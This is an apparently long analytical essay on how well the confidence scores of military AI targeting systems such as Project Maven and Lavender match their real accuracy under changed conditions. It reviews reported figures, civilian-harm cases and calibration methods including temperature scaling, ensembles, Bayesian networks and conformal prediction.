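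Maven's developers sent their first models to a base in Somalia in December 2017. The models treated each video frame as a separate picture, so the marks around objects flickered, as Manson explains to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). They also marked far too much, and analysts soon stopped using them. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses. The models became more useful after someone who understood the analysts' work came to help, and during one live raid they found a person in the bushes whom human screeners had missed. Even so, according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

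This is an accuracy figure, and it isn't clear what was counted. Suppose a truck stays in view for 300 frames and the software finds it in 150 of them. The software also mistakes ten rocks for trucks, for three frames each. Then 150 of 180 detections (83 percent) are right if counted by frame, but only one of 11 (9 percent) is right if counted by object. A calibration figure would be ambiguous in the same way, and an operator deciding whether to look more closely at something cares about objects.

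The Somalia figure is also weak evidence about distribution shift. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. If so, the models did badly in roughly the place their training footage came from. Col. Drew Cukor, who ran the project, had chosen to use barely tested software in live wars. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that he argued this was the only way to improve it.

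Such accuracy figures would be evidence about calibration if the software's confidence threshold were known. Detection software usually shows only the objects whose confidence exceeds some threshold. If the threshold was 0.6, the average confidence of the detections shown was above 0.6. If fewer than half of those detections were right, the software was overconfident by at least 10 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a calibrated model could have had the same error rate. Maven's thresholds in Somalia aren't public.

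Changes in the list of classes make earlier and later figures harder to compare. Manson told Democracy Now! in *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of Maven's suppliers, at one point found the finer classes too difficult and cut the list to people and vehicles. The original aim had been to tell men, women and children apart. A model that labels a child a "person" is correct under the short list but may be wrong under the long one, so its measured accuracy can rise without the model improving. Its confidence may also become better calibrated, but for an easier question than the one a commander must answer under the laws of war.

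### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

Models with a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure, "30 percent accuracy or lower". The background changed from dusty yellow ground to green jungle, and the objects also differed, so more than one kind of shift may have contributed to the drop.

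Both figures measure accuracy, which could have dropped by this much whether or not the models stayed calibrated. Suppose the models' average confidence in Afghanistan was 0.7, in line with their success rate. If it fell to 0.3 in the Philippines, the models stayed calibrated on average, and the low scores would have warned operators that the software was often wrong. If it stayed at 0.7, operators saw confidence scores that were on average 40 percentage points too high.

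I expect something closer to the second case, because neural networks' confidence scores often stay high on unfamiliar inputs, but there isn't enough public information to confirm this.

 

### Snow, wrecked tanks and retraining in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US forces began using Maven to find Russian equipment. Manson told The Wire China that the models couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing strike damage. She said "detection scores" fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

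"Detection score" almost certainly means accuracy here, since she is explaining what the models failed to recognise. But engineers also use the term for the confidence a model gives to a detection. If the models' own confidence fell to 0.1 or 0.3 in the snow, that would be a good sign for calibration and the opposite of what Simpson described.

To repair the models, the Americans moved satellites to collect more images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the models on the new images. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business asking for a better algorithm, and models being retrained overnight. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and in 2021–22 the team narrowed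 more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine.

Detection scores then "started to come back up", Manson told The Wire China, though it took time. She gave no figure for the recovery. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed 267, according to Kraus. That count doesn't show what share of the targets were real.

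Nothing public shows whether retraining restored calibration as well as accuracy. There are reasons for doubt:

- The tanks in the column stood in the open on a road, in one region and one season. A model calibrated on them could be overconfident about tanks dug in under trees in July.
- Training for many rounds on a small set of new images can raise confidence faster than accuracy, as Guo and colleagues found with ordinary photographs.
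- Choosing among many models flatters the winners. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 60 percent and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 72 percent on a test of 100 images. It will do worse in the field.

Long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it was still producing ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The chance that a given detection is right depends on how many real targets there are per square kilometre. Suppose the software finds every vehicle. In 100 square kilometres of countryside with 50 military vehicles, it would report 50 real targets and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its detections would be right. In a single square kilometre with 200 vehicles, it would report 200 real targets and ten false ones, so about 95 percent would be right.

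A calibrated model would therefore have to give much lower probabilities in the countryside than in the packed area, even when the images look alike. Software that computes confidence from the pixels around one vehicle can't do that unless it also accounts for the local density of targets.

### Figures since then

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts. It reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in bad conditions. Bloomberg attributed the last figure to US officials, and *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an article first published by The Independent, repeats it. The Maven figures describe the models of that time.

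Comparisons between the software and human analysts are contentious. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled for a long time to judge its models because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that software can search areas too large for any group of analysts, leaving people to check what it finds. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in one replay of drone video, Maven took less than a second to notice a shepherd walking into the scene of a planned strike, while an analyst had taken 40 seconds. This is a single measurement of speed, but it shows why a force might want software that is less accurate than its analysts, provided that the analysts know how far to trust each detection.

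Newer reporting gives fewer numbers. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it measures this by how few people a targeting cell needs. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can be enough to break the tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones the military wanted to use it on.

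She also told him about an argument for using such software anyway. In a war over Taiwan, the military might declare a section of sea hostile and give civilian ships time to leave. The software would then only need to detect that something was there.

This argument relies on the base rate. If nearly every ship in the area is hostile, even a modest score justifies a high probability that a given ship is hostile, but not if the fishing boats are still there. Every ship's probability depends on the same assumption about which ships have left, so if it is wrong, all the probabilities are wrong in the same direction.

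### Vehicles that the software misses

A Ukrainian developer says that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is a single estimate of missed targets, and it doesn't measure how reliable the software is when it does find a target.

A detector can miss most of the tanks in an area and still be calibrated on its detections. Suppose it marks 40 objects with a confidence of 0.9, and 36 of them are tanks. It is calibrated at 0.9, even if it missed another 64 tanks hidden under nets nearby. It assigns no confidence to the tanks it missed, so a reliability diagram drawn from its detections leaves them out.

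Missed targets matter when someone draws a conclusion from a search that found nothing. Suppose half the woods in a district hide a tank, and the software finds a hidden tank 45 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If it searches a wood and finds nothing, the chance that a tank is there falls only from 50 to 35 percent. A force that wants to send infantry through the wood needs the lower figure, and testers would have to check its calibration separately.

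### From finding vehicles to identifying enemies

All the Maven figures so far concern what an object is, but a decision to strike also depends on whose it is. Shabibi describes a case from 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

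According to Barakat, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A calibrated estimate of 0.99 for "vehicle" is compatible with any probability that the people inside are fighters. The case therefore concerns the inference from "vehicle" to "fighters", and isn't evidence about the accuracy or calibration of Maven's object detection. Nothing public indicates that anyone put a probability on that inference.

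Outsiders also can't easily match detections with results. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. If that is true inside the military as well, nobody can compare the software's confidence with what those strikes hit.

Israel's Lavender system reportedly rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. His sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent had a Hamas affiliation. They said the army then approved wider use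 of the lists.

The 90 percent is an accuracy figure, the share of people rated above a cut-off who were correctly identified. To check calibration, the staff would have had to compare groups with different ratings and see, for example, whether about 70 percent of the people rated 70 were militants. Nothing in the report suggests that they did this or that the ratings were meant as percentages.

Sampling error isn't the main problem with the figure. With 300 names, it would be only about 3 percentage points either way. The larger doubts concern what the checkers were checking and how long the answer stayed valid:

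- The checkers had intelligence files to compare the names with, and no independent ground truth. If Lavender drew on the same files, an error in them could survive the check.
- One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, because the people building it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. An affiliation with Hamas also doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target.
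- People in a war zone change phones or pass them on to relatives, as another source pointed out. A system that relies on phone data can become less accurate within weeks of its test.
- The number of people on the list changed with how broadly the army defined an operative. If a list of 10,000 names is 90 percent right, and a broader definition adds 10,000 names that are 60 percent right, the longer list is only 75 percent right.

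Even at face value, an error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. If they do, the 90 percent describes an early step and not the final list of targets. Abraham's sources said that the human check often took about 20 seconds and mostly confirmed that the target was male. The two accounts can't both describe normal practice, and there is no public data to decide between them.

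### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the strike killed over 170 people, most of them students. The Pentagon had used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the campaign, so people soon suspected the software.

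By 31 March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in the strike, according to Democracy Now! Manson said on the same programme that nobody had publicly confirmed that the United States carried it out. In May, Klare cited a New York Times report, based on information from US officials, that the investigation had found the United States responsible. The investigation was still under way at that point.

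Reporting on the cause of the Minab strike has pointed to old target data. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) quotes the view that people had failed to update a database. If so, the strike could have happened without any classifier producing a wrong score. An image model might have correctly detected a building with high confidence, and the error would be in a record that described the building's earlier use. Better-calibrated classifiers might therefore not prevent strikes like this one.

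Calibration still applies to the record, however. An entry that lists a building as military, with no probability and no date, invites the reader to treat it as certain. A database could instead store the probability that the entry was right on the day an analyst checked it, and lower that probability as time passes. Suppose that the probability was 0.95 on the day of the check, and that a fixed share of military buildings passes into civilian use each year. If none changes back, the probability after t years is

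0.95 × (1 − yearly share)^t.

| Share changing use each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The result depends heavily on the share of sites that change each year, which an armed force would have to measure. It could take a random sample of old entries, recheck the sites and count how many had changed. The share would probably differ between missile silos and ordinary buildings on the edge of a base, so a single rate for the whole database would be calibrated on average but wrong for both types of site.

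A probability that fell as the database entry aged would have given a reason to look again at the building in Minab, though it wouldn't have identified the building as a school. It would also have given new evidence more weight. Suppose an analyst sees a playground, and playgrounds are 50 times as common at schools as at military buildings. If a school is the only alternative, a probability of a military building that has fallen to 0.70 with age drops to 0.04, while one still at 0.95 drops only to 0.28. If the database records the entry as certain, the probability stays at 1 whatever the analyst sees, because Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of exactly 1.

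Small errors in these probabilities matter at the pace of this campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each target had a true probability of 0.99 of being military, about ten would be expected not to be military. If the entries had gone out of date and the true probability had fallen to 0.90 while the database still listed 0.99, the expected number would be about 100.

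## Recalibration, ensembles and Bayesian networks under shift

If the confidence of the Air Force's missile-recognition program had fallen along with its accuracy, the testers would at least have had a warning. Some methods meant to produce this behaviour adjust the output of a trained network, and others average the predictions of many networks. None needs labels from the new theatre, so each relies on an assumption about how the new images relate to the old ones.

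### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence with labelled images that the developers kept out of training. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the held-out images and record its raw scores.
2. Divide every raw score by the same number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax.
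3. Choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these images.
4. Freeze T and use it for every later image.

Raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus give a confidence of 0.84 in "tank". Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 reduces them to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.63. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

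*Isotonic regression* replaces temperature scaling's single number with a step function. Suppose the developers have 100 held-out cases at each of four confidence levels, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares of correct answers are 0.55, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.80. Accuracy should rise with confidence, but it drops from 0.70 to 0.64 between the 0.7 and 0.8 levels, so the method pools those two groups and gives both the value 0.67. The resulting lookup table turns 0.6 into 0.55, both 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.67, and 0.9 into 0.80. Isotonic regression can correct many patterns of miscalibration, but it needs more labelled cases than temperature scaling because it estimates each step separately.

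Neither method responds to unfamiliar images. Suppose a two-class detector reports a confidence of 0.95 at home but is right only 85 percent of the time. A temperature of 1.7 lowers the 0.95 to 0.85. In a new theatre, detections with the same original score are right only 60 percent of the time. Correcting them would take a temperature of about 7.3, but the temperature is fixed at 1.7 and still produces 0.85, which is 25 percentage points too high. The confidence falls only if the network's raw scores happen to shrink on the new images.

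### Averaging over many networks

To build a *deep ensemble*, developers train the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and average the resulting probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar images, because training pushed them towards the same answers, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.15 for "tank", the ensemble gives 0.56.

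But networks in an ensemble can also agree because they have all learned the same misleading feature. If every tank in the training images stood on the same gravel range, the networks may all have learned to recognise gravel, and may then give a bus parked on gravel a 0.98 probability of being a tank. The MSTAR radar dataset can lead to this failure. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, warn that its backgrounds are so strongly correlated that recognition rates can stay high even when the vehicle is missing from the image.

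A variant called the bootstrap trains each network on its own random resample of the training images, which repeats some images and omits others. The networks' predictions then also differ because the networks learned from different data. This helps when a prediction depends on a few unusual images, but not with the gravel, which is in every resample.

*Monte Carlo dropout* produces many predictions from one network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and average the predictions. If the result depends on only a few units, the predictions vary between runs and the averaged confidence falls. However, all the runs use the same trained weights, so they are likely to share more mistakes than separately trained networks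 do.

A *Bayesian neural network* assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. It starts from a prior distribution, raises the probability of settings that explain the training data, and averages over all of them:

P(label | image, data) = ∫ P(label | image, weights) × P(weights | data) d(weights).

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. There are two main ways to approximate it:

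- Sampling methods, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo, wander through the possible settings and visit each in proportion to its probability. The approximation improves with computing time, and a large network may need a great deal of it.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually one that treats all the weights as independent, and finds the member closest to the true distribution. This is much cheaper, but extra computing time can't remove the error that comes from the simple family.

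In principle, a Bayesian network should handle the gravel better. Settings that rely on the tank's hull and settings that rely on the ground fit the training data equally well, so both should keep some probability, and they make different predictions for the bus. In practice, the prior may give the hull settings almost no probability, or the approximation to the posterior may miss them.

Averaging does nothing about concept shift, because every network will have learned the same outdated label for the requisitioned truck.

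### The 2019 benchmark

Later work still cites the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues at Google. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and newsgroup posts and to predict clicks on advertisements. They compared a plain network with temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, dropout and variational inference. Then they made the test data less and less like the training data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random new ones.

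The table gives the ECE over the distorted test sets. The first number in each cell is the median, and the second is the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
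| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | not run | 0.254 / 0.254 |

Temperature scaling on old data worked well under mild distortion but deteriorated as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10, its second number is nearly four times its median. It still beat the plain network on photographs, so saying that it "fails under shift" slightly overstates the problem there. On the advertisements, it was worse than no recalibration by both ECE and Brier score.

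Ensembles were the best calibrated on badly distorted photographs. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium and heavy distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, which matters on a small drone because even five need about five times the memory and computation of one. Temperature scaling adds almost nothing to either.

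The ranking of the methods varied between datasets. Variational inference did best on heavily shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on unshifted ones, and did worst on the advertisements. Ensembles had the best Brier scores on the advertisements at most levels of shift but were only average by ECE, because the Brier score also measures discrimination. The versions that need less computation, which apply dropout or variational inference only to a network's last layer, did worse than the plain network on shifted photographs.

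Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased, and the ranking shows only which methods got worse more slowly.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Artificial blur is a poor substitute for a new country or a new camera. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the shift came from real differences between sets of images:

- Two tasks used photographs of familiar classes with new subtypes.
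- A third used wildlife cameras in new places, with 182 classes to tell apart.
- Four were medical: mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another database, tissue slides from other hospitals, and eye images. The eye images came from the United States, India and France, and the equipment ranged from high-quality scanners to phone cameras.
- The last moved from photographs to sketches, paintings and clip art.

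Some of these shifts resemble military changes. A new scanner is a little like a new radar, and a new subtype is like a tank model missing from the training data. But none of the tasks is military, and no opponent chooses the shift in any of them.

The clearest gains came from *foundation models*, which are large networks already trained on very broad collections of images. Classifiers fine-tuned from these models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. Size doesn't explain the difference, because among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

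Ensembles also helped, even with only three members. An ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best calibration overall. The study left out Bayesian networks, but it cites a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling improved calibration under shift more than any single Bayesian method did.

For a single model, the most effective step was adding pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images used for recalibration. The researchers added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to any class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks.

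The likely explanation is that the textures only raise the temperature, which lowers the confidence on every image. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, so it can't learn from the textures to recognise strange images. In the two-class example above, suppose the textures raise the temperature from 1.7 to 3. The confidence becomes 0.73 everywhere. In the new theatre, where 60 percent of the answers are right, the error shrinks from 25 points to 13. At home, where 85 percent are right, the detector is now 12 points underconfident.

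In the study, methods that improved calibration under shift, especially those using textures, often made it worse on familiar data. This trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks.

Methods designed for shift were often no better than simple ones. Energy-based calibration sets a separate temperature for each image, using a quantity calculated from its raw scores. Its developers had reported leading results on artificial distortions, but temperature scaling did at least as well once it had access to the textures that the energy-based method used. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature based on an image's distance from the training images in the network's internal features. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

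The researchers also tried to prevent overconfidence during training. *Label smoothing* trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class, and *entropy regularisation* rewards it for spreading probability across classes. Without recalibration, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved the error on the two subtype tasks. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the standard one.

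Recalibrating each ensemble member before averaging gave better results under shift, while recalibrating the finished ensemble gave better results on unshifted data. This is probably because averaging itself lowers confidence. Suppose each member has an average confidence of 0.90 on unshifted data and is right 90 percent of the time. Because the members sometimes disagree, the ensemble's average confidence is lower, perhaps 0.87, while its accuracy rises to perhaps 92 percent. The ensemble is therefore underconfident on unshifted data, which offsets some of its overconfidence under shift. Recalibrating after averaging removes this offset. Textures often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because they further reduced confidence that averaging had already lowered.

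Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that a network's ECE often reaches its minimum early in training and then rises, while accuracy improves only slightly. In one run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest at pass 60. They save a copy of the network from about that point and penalise the later network for moving too far from the copy's predictions. They report better calibration than rival methods on eight models, including language models. Their comparison on photographs uses test images from the same benchmarks as the training images, so it doesn't show how the method behaves after a change of theatre. Even so, a team that retrains a target classifier overnight could track ECE as well as accuracy and stop earlier.

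### Hyperspectral target detection

A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow bands of light for each pixel, which can reveal a target that is smaller than a pixel or partly hidden by leaves. The most direct comparison of uncertainty methods on such data comes from Sandia, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, Ries, Michalenko and colleagues trained small networks on the left half of a simulated suburb of Rochester, New York, and tested them on the right half. The scene contained 125 green discs as targets.

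Each method gives a range of plausible probabilities that a pixel contains a target. The researchers called a pixel "high-confidence" if its whole 80 percent range lay above 0.8 or below 0.2. Software could classify those pixels automatically and leave the rest to analysts.

The Bayesian network fitted by sampling put 81 percent of the test pixels in the high-confidence set, while the one fitted by variational inference put 27 percent there. With more than 1.5 million test pixels, analysts would have about 285,000 left to examine with the first method and about 1.1 million with the second. A larger high-confidence set isn't necessarily better, since an overconfident method would also produce one.

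The researchers couldn't tell from the scene which method was right, because a pixel either contains a disc or doesn't, and its true probability of containing one is unknown. They therefore invented a two-class problem in which they knew every true probability. They generated 100 datasets from it and counted how often each method's 90 percent range contained the true value.

| Method | High-confidence pixels in the suburb | 90% ranges containing the true probability (invented problem) | ECE (invented problem) |
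|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, by sampling | 81% | 91% | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 78% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74% | 67% | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 71% | 48% | 0.04 |
| Bayesian, by variational inference | 27% | 59% | 0.08 |

Four of the methods had the same ECE, but their ranges contained the true probability from 48 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the method. The deep ensemble's average probabilities were as well calibrated as any other method's, but its members agreed too closely, so the spread between them understated how far the average might be from the true probability. An operator could reasonably use the ensemble's 0.7 as a probability but shouldn't rely much on a displayed range of 0.68 to 0.72.

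Ries and colleagues at Sandia conclude that users with little data should be cautious about deep ensembles, and they suggest the bootstrap, which takes the same computation to run. Their study and the 2019 benchmark seem to disagree because they measured different things. Ovadia and colleagues ranked methods on their average probabilities under shift, while Ries and colleagues ranked them on their ranges, using unshifted data. Both halves of the Sandia suburb came from one simulated scene and one simulated sensor. Ries and colleagues do cite a 2021 study by Kompa and colleagues that added shift, in which classifiers' prediction sets had adequate coverage on familiar data but generally poor coverage once the data changed.

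Identifying materials is also difficult because several can have similar spectra. Klein, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning for hyperspectral target detection and identification*, point out that neural networks tend to pick one class with high confidence even when several could match. They also compared an ensemble with an older linear method on airborne infrared data containing real targets. A force that already has a linear method could run it alongside the network and re-examine cases where their results differ.

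### Radar images from a new angle

Radar researchers have a standard test for a change of viewing angle. They train on MSTAR images in which the radar looks down at 17 degrees, and test on the same three vehicle types at 30 and 45 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf put the average accuracy of published methods at 98.15 percent at 30 degrees and 76.32 percent at 45. (The 18 results they list average slightly less, about 96 and 73 percent.)

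Results under the smaller change poorly predicted results under the larger one. The method with the highest accuracy at 30 degrees, 99.61 percent, ranked sixteenth of 18 at 45 degrees, with 70.87 percent. The best method at 45 degrees reached 91.72 percent, and the worst reached 36.32 percent, little better than guessing among three types.

All of these figures are accuracies, and the survey doesn't report confidence. If a network's average confidence stayed at 0.98 while its accuracy fell to 76 percent, its ECE would be at least 0.22. Many of the 18 methods also don't naturally produce probabilities. They find the stored vehicle images that best reconstruct the new one and output a reconstruction error, which someone would have to convert into a probability.

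Radar researchers' evaluation habits haven't changed much since. Zhou and colleagues list the measures they commonly use: accuracy, false alarm rate, F1 score, and mean average precision and recall. None of them measures calibration. A team that can calculate a classifier's accuracy already has the data for a reliability diagram, provided the classifier outputs a confidence. Such diagrams would be more informative on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with about 194,000 images of 40 vehicle types, than on MSTAR, which has ten types.

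### Rejecting unknown vehicles

A classifier can identify only the vehicle types it was trained on, so developers can add a separate test to reject unfamiliar vehicles. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, try this with ensembles of radar classifiers in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They train the networks mostly or entirely on synthetic images and test them on measured ones, so the experiment combines unknown vehicles with the gap between simulation and reality.

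The method works as follows:

1. The developers choose ten vehicle types as mission targets, which the networks must name. They choose three more as known "confusers", which the networks must learn to reject, and keep further types out of training altogether.
2. They train 25 networks from different starting weights, with between 0 and 250 measured images added to the synthetic ones.
3. Training pushes the internal features of mission targets towards large values and those of confusers towards zero.
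4. For a new image, the software averages the size of these features over the networks. Below a threshold it rejects the vehicle, and above the threshold it names a type.

Flynn and colleagues' simplest method averages the networks' raw scores and then applies softmax. This gives a confident outlier more influence than averaging probabilities would. Suppose the raw score for "tank" minus the raw score for "truck" is 8, 0 and −2 in three networks. Averaging the scores gives a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88 in "tank", while averaging the three probabilities gives 0.54. They acknowledge that a few strong errors can skew the result, and they also try a small extra network that learns a weight for each member. They call this "Weighted Model Calibration", but they use it to reduce confident errors and judge it by accuracy, not by whether its probabilities match observed frequencies.

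Their other measure is how well the size of the features separates mission targets from confusers. This measures discrimination and doesn't show how reliable the software's names are for the vehicles it doesn't reject. Suppose the test rejects 90 percent of unknown vehicles and wrongly rejects 10 percent of known ones. If 5 percent of the vehicles in an area are of unknown types, fewer than 1 percent of those that pass will be unknown. If the enemy brings in new equipment and half the vehicles are unknown, the figure rises to 10 percent. Every name the software gives those unknown vehicles is wrong, so its accuracy on the vehicles that pass can't exceed 90 percent, whatever confidence it reports.

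Setting the threshold is also hard. Flynn and colleagues choose the value that maximises the share of confusers caught minus the share of mission targets wrongly rejected. Nobody has images of the unknown vehicles a system will meet in the field, so developers must estimate the first share using stand-ins. A new enemy tank may resemble a known tank more closely than any stand-in does.

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes absent from the training data. Ensembles did best, but even their answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right less than 65 percent of the time.

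### Choosing a method for a new theatre

When a force must send a classifier somewhere new without local labels, the civilian results support a default of fine-tuning several foundation models, applying temperature scaling to each one on home data, and averaging their probabilities. None of these studies suggests that a single network with one fixed temperature would be safer. The case is weaker for radar, because most foundation models were trained on ordinary photographs.

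Ensembles ranked first on CIFAR-10, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.11 on a quarter of the distorted test sets. A method's rank doesn't show how large its error is, so a commander who knows only that the software uses the best available method can't tell whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 88% of the time or 60%.

Even a careful trial on home ranges can also lead buyers to pick the wrong method. An ensemble recalibrated after averaging will tend to look better there than one whose members were recalibrated first, but then do worse abroad. A useful trial would hold back data from a whole sensor, season or region from both training and recalibration, and compare the methods on that data. The radar results suggest that the held-back data should include large changes from the training data as well as small ones.

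Lowering confidence is sometimes the wrong correction. Near the front, a detector calibrated on an even mix of vehicles is already underconfident, and textures or a higher temperature would make that worse. The base-rate correction would help, but it relies on good calibration at home, which some methods that help under shift worsen. A force with a good estimate of the local base rate may therefore be better off preserving calibration at home and then correcting for the base rate.

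Ensembles can also help analysts choose which images to check, even when their probabilities aren't calibrated. If analysts have time to check only a few hundred images from a new theatre, they can start with those on which the networks disagree most. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because ranking by disagreement won't pick out images on which every network makes the same mistake.

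## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee requires

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels, such as {tank, truck}, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Recalibration and ensembles instead change the probability attached to each label. The method's *coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. It is attractive because its mathematical guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that usually fails when the theatre changes.

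### Building a prediction set

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. Train the network and freeze it, keeping back n labelled images that it has never seen.
2. Score how badly the network's output fits the true label of each of these images. A common score, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses, is one minus the softmax probability of the true label.
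3. Choose a permitted error rate a. Sort the scores and take the ceil((n + 1)(1 − a))-th smallest as the threshold, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each possible label would have, and keep every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 images and a = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.30. An image with probabilities of 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus gets the set {tank}, and one with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets {tank, truck}. If the network has ten vehicle types to choose from and none has a probability of at least 0.30, the set is empty.

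Researchers call the held-out images calibration cases, although the method does not change the network's probabilities. A 90 percent guarantee needs at least nine calibration cases to be useful, and a 99 percent guarantee needs at least 99. With only eight cases, the threshold for a 90 percent guarantee would be the ninth smallest score. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is set to infinity and every prediction set contains every label.

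### Where exchangeability enters

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof based on ranks. It ranks the score of the new image's true label, which the software can't see, among the 99 old scores. If the 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties).

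The set contains the true label if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 lowest of all 100, which has a probability of 90/100. For other numbers of cases, coverage is at least 1 − a and, without ties, at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1).

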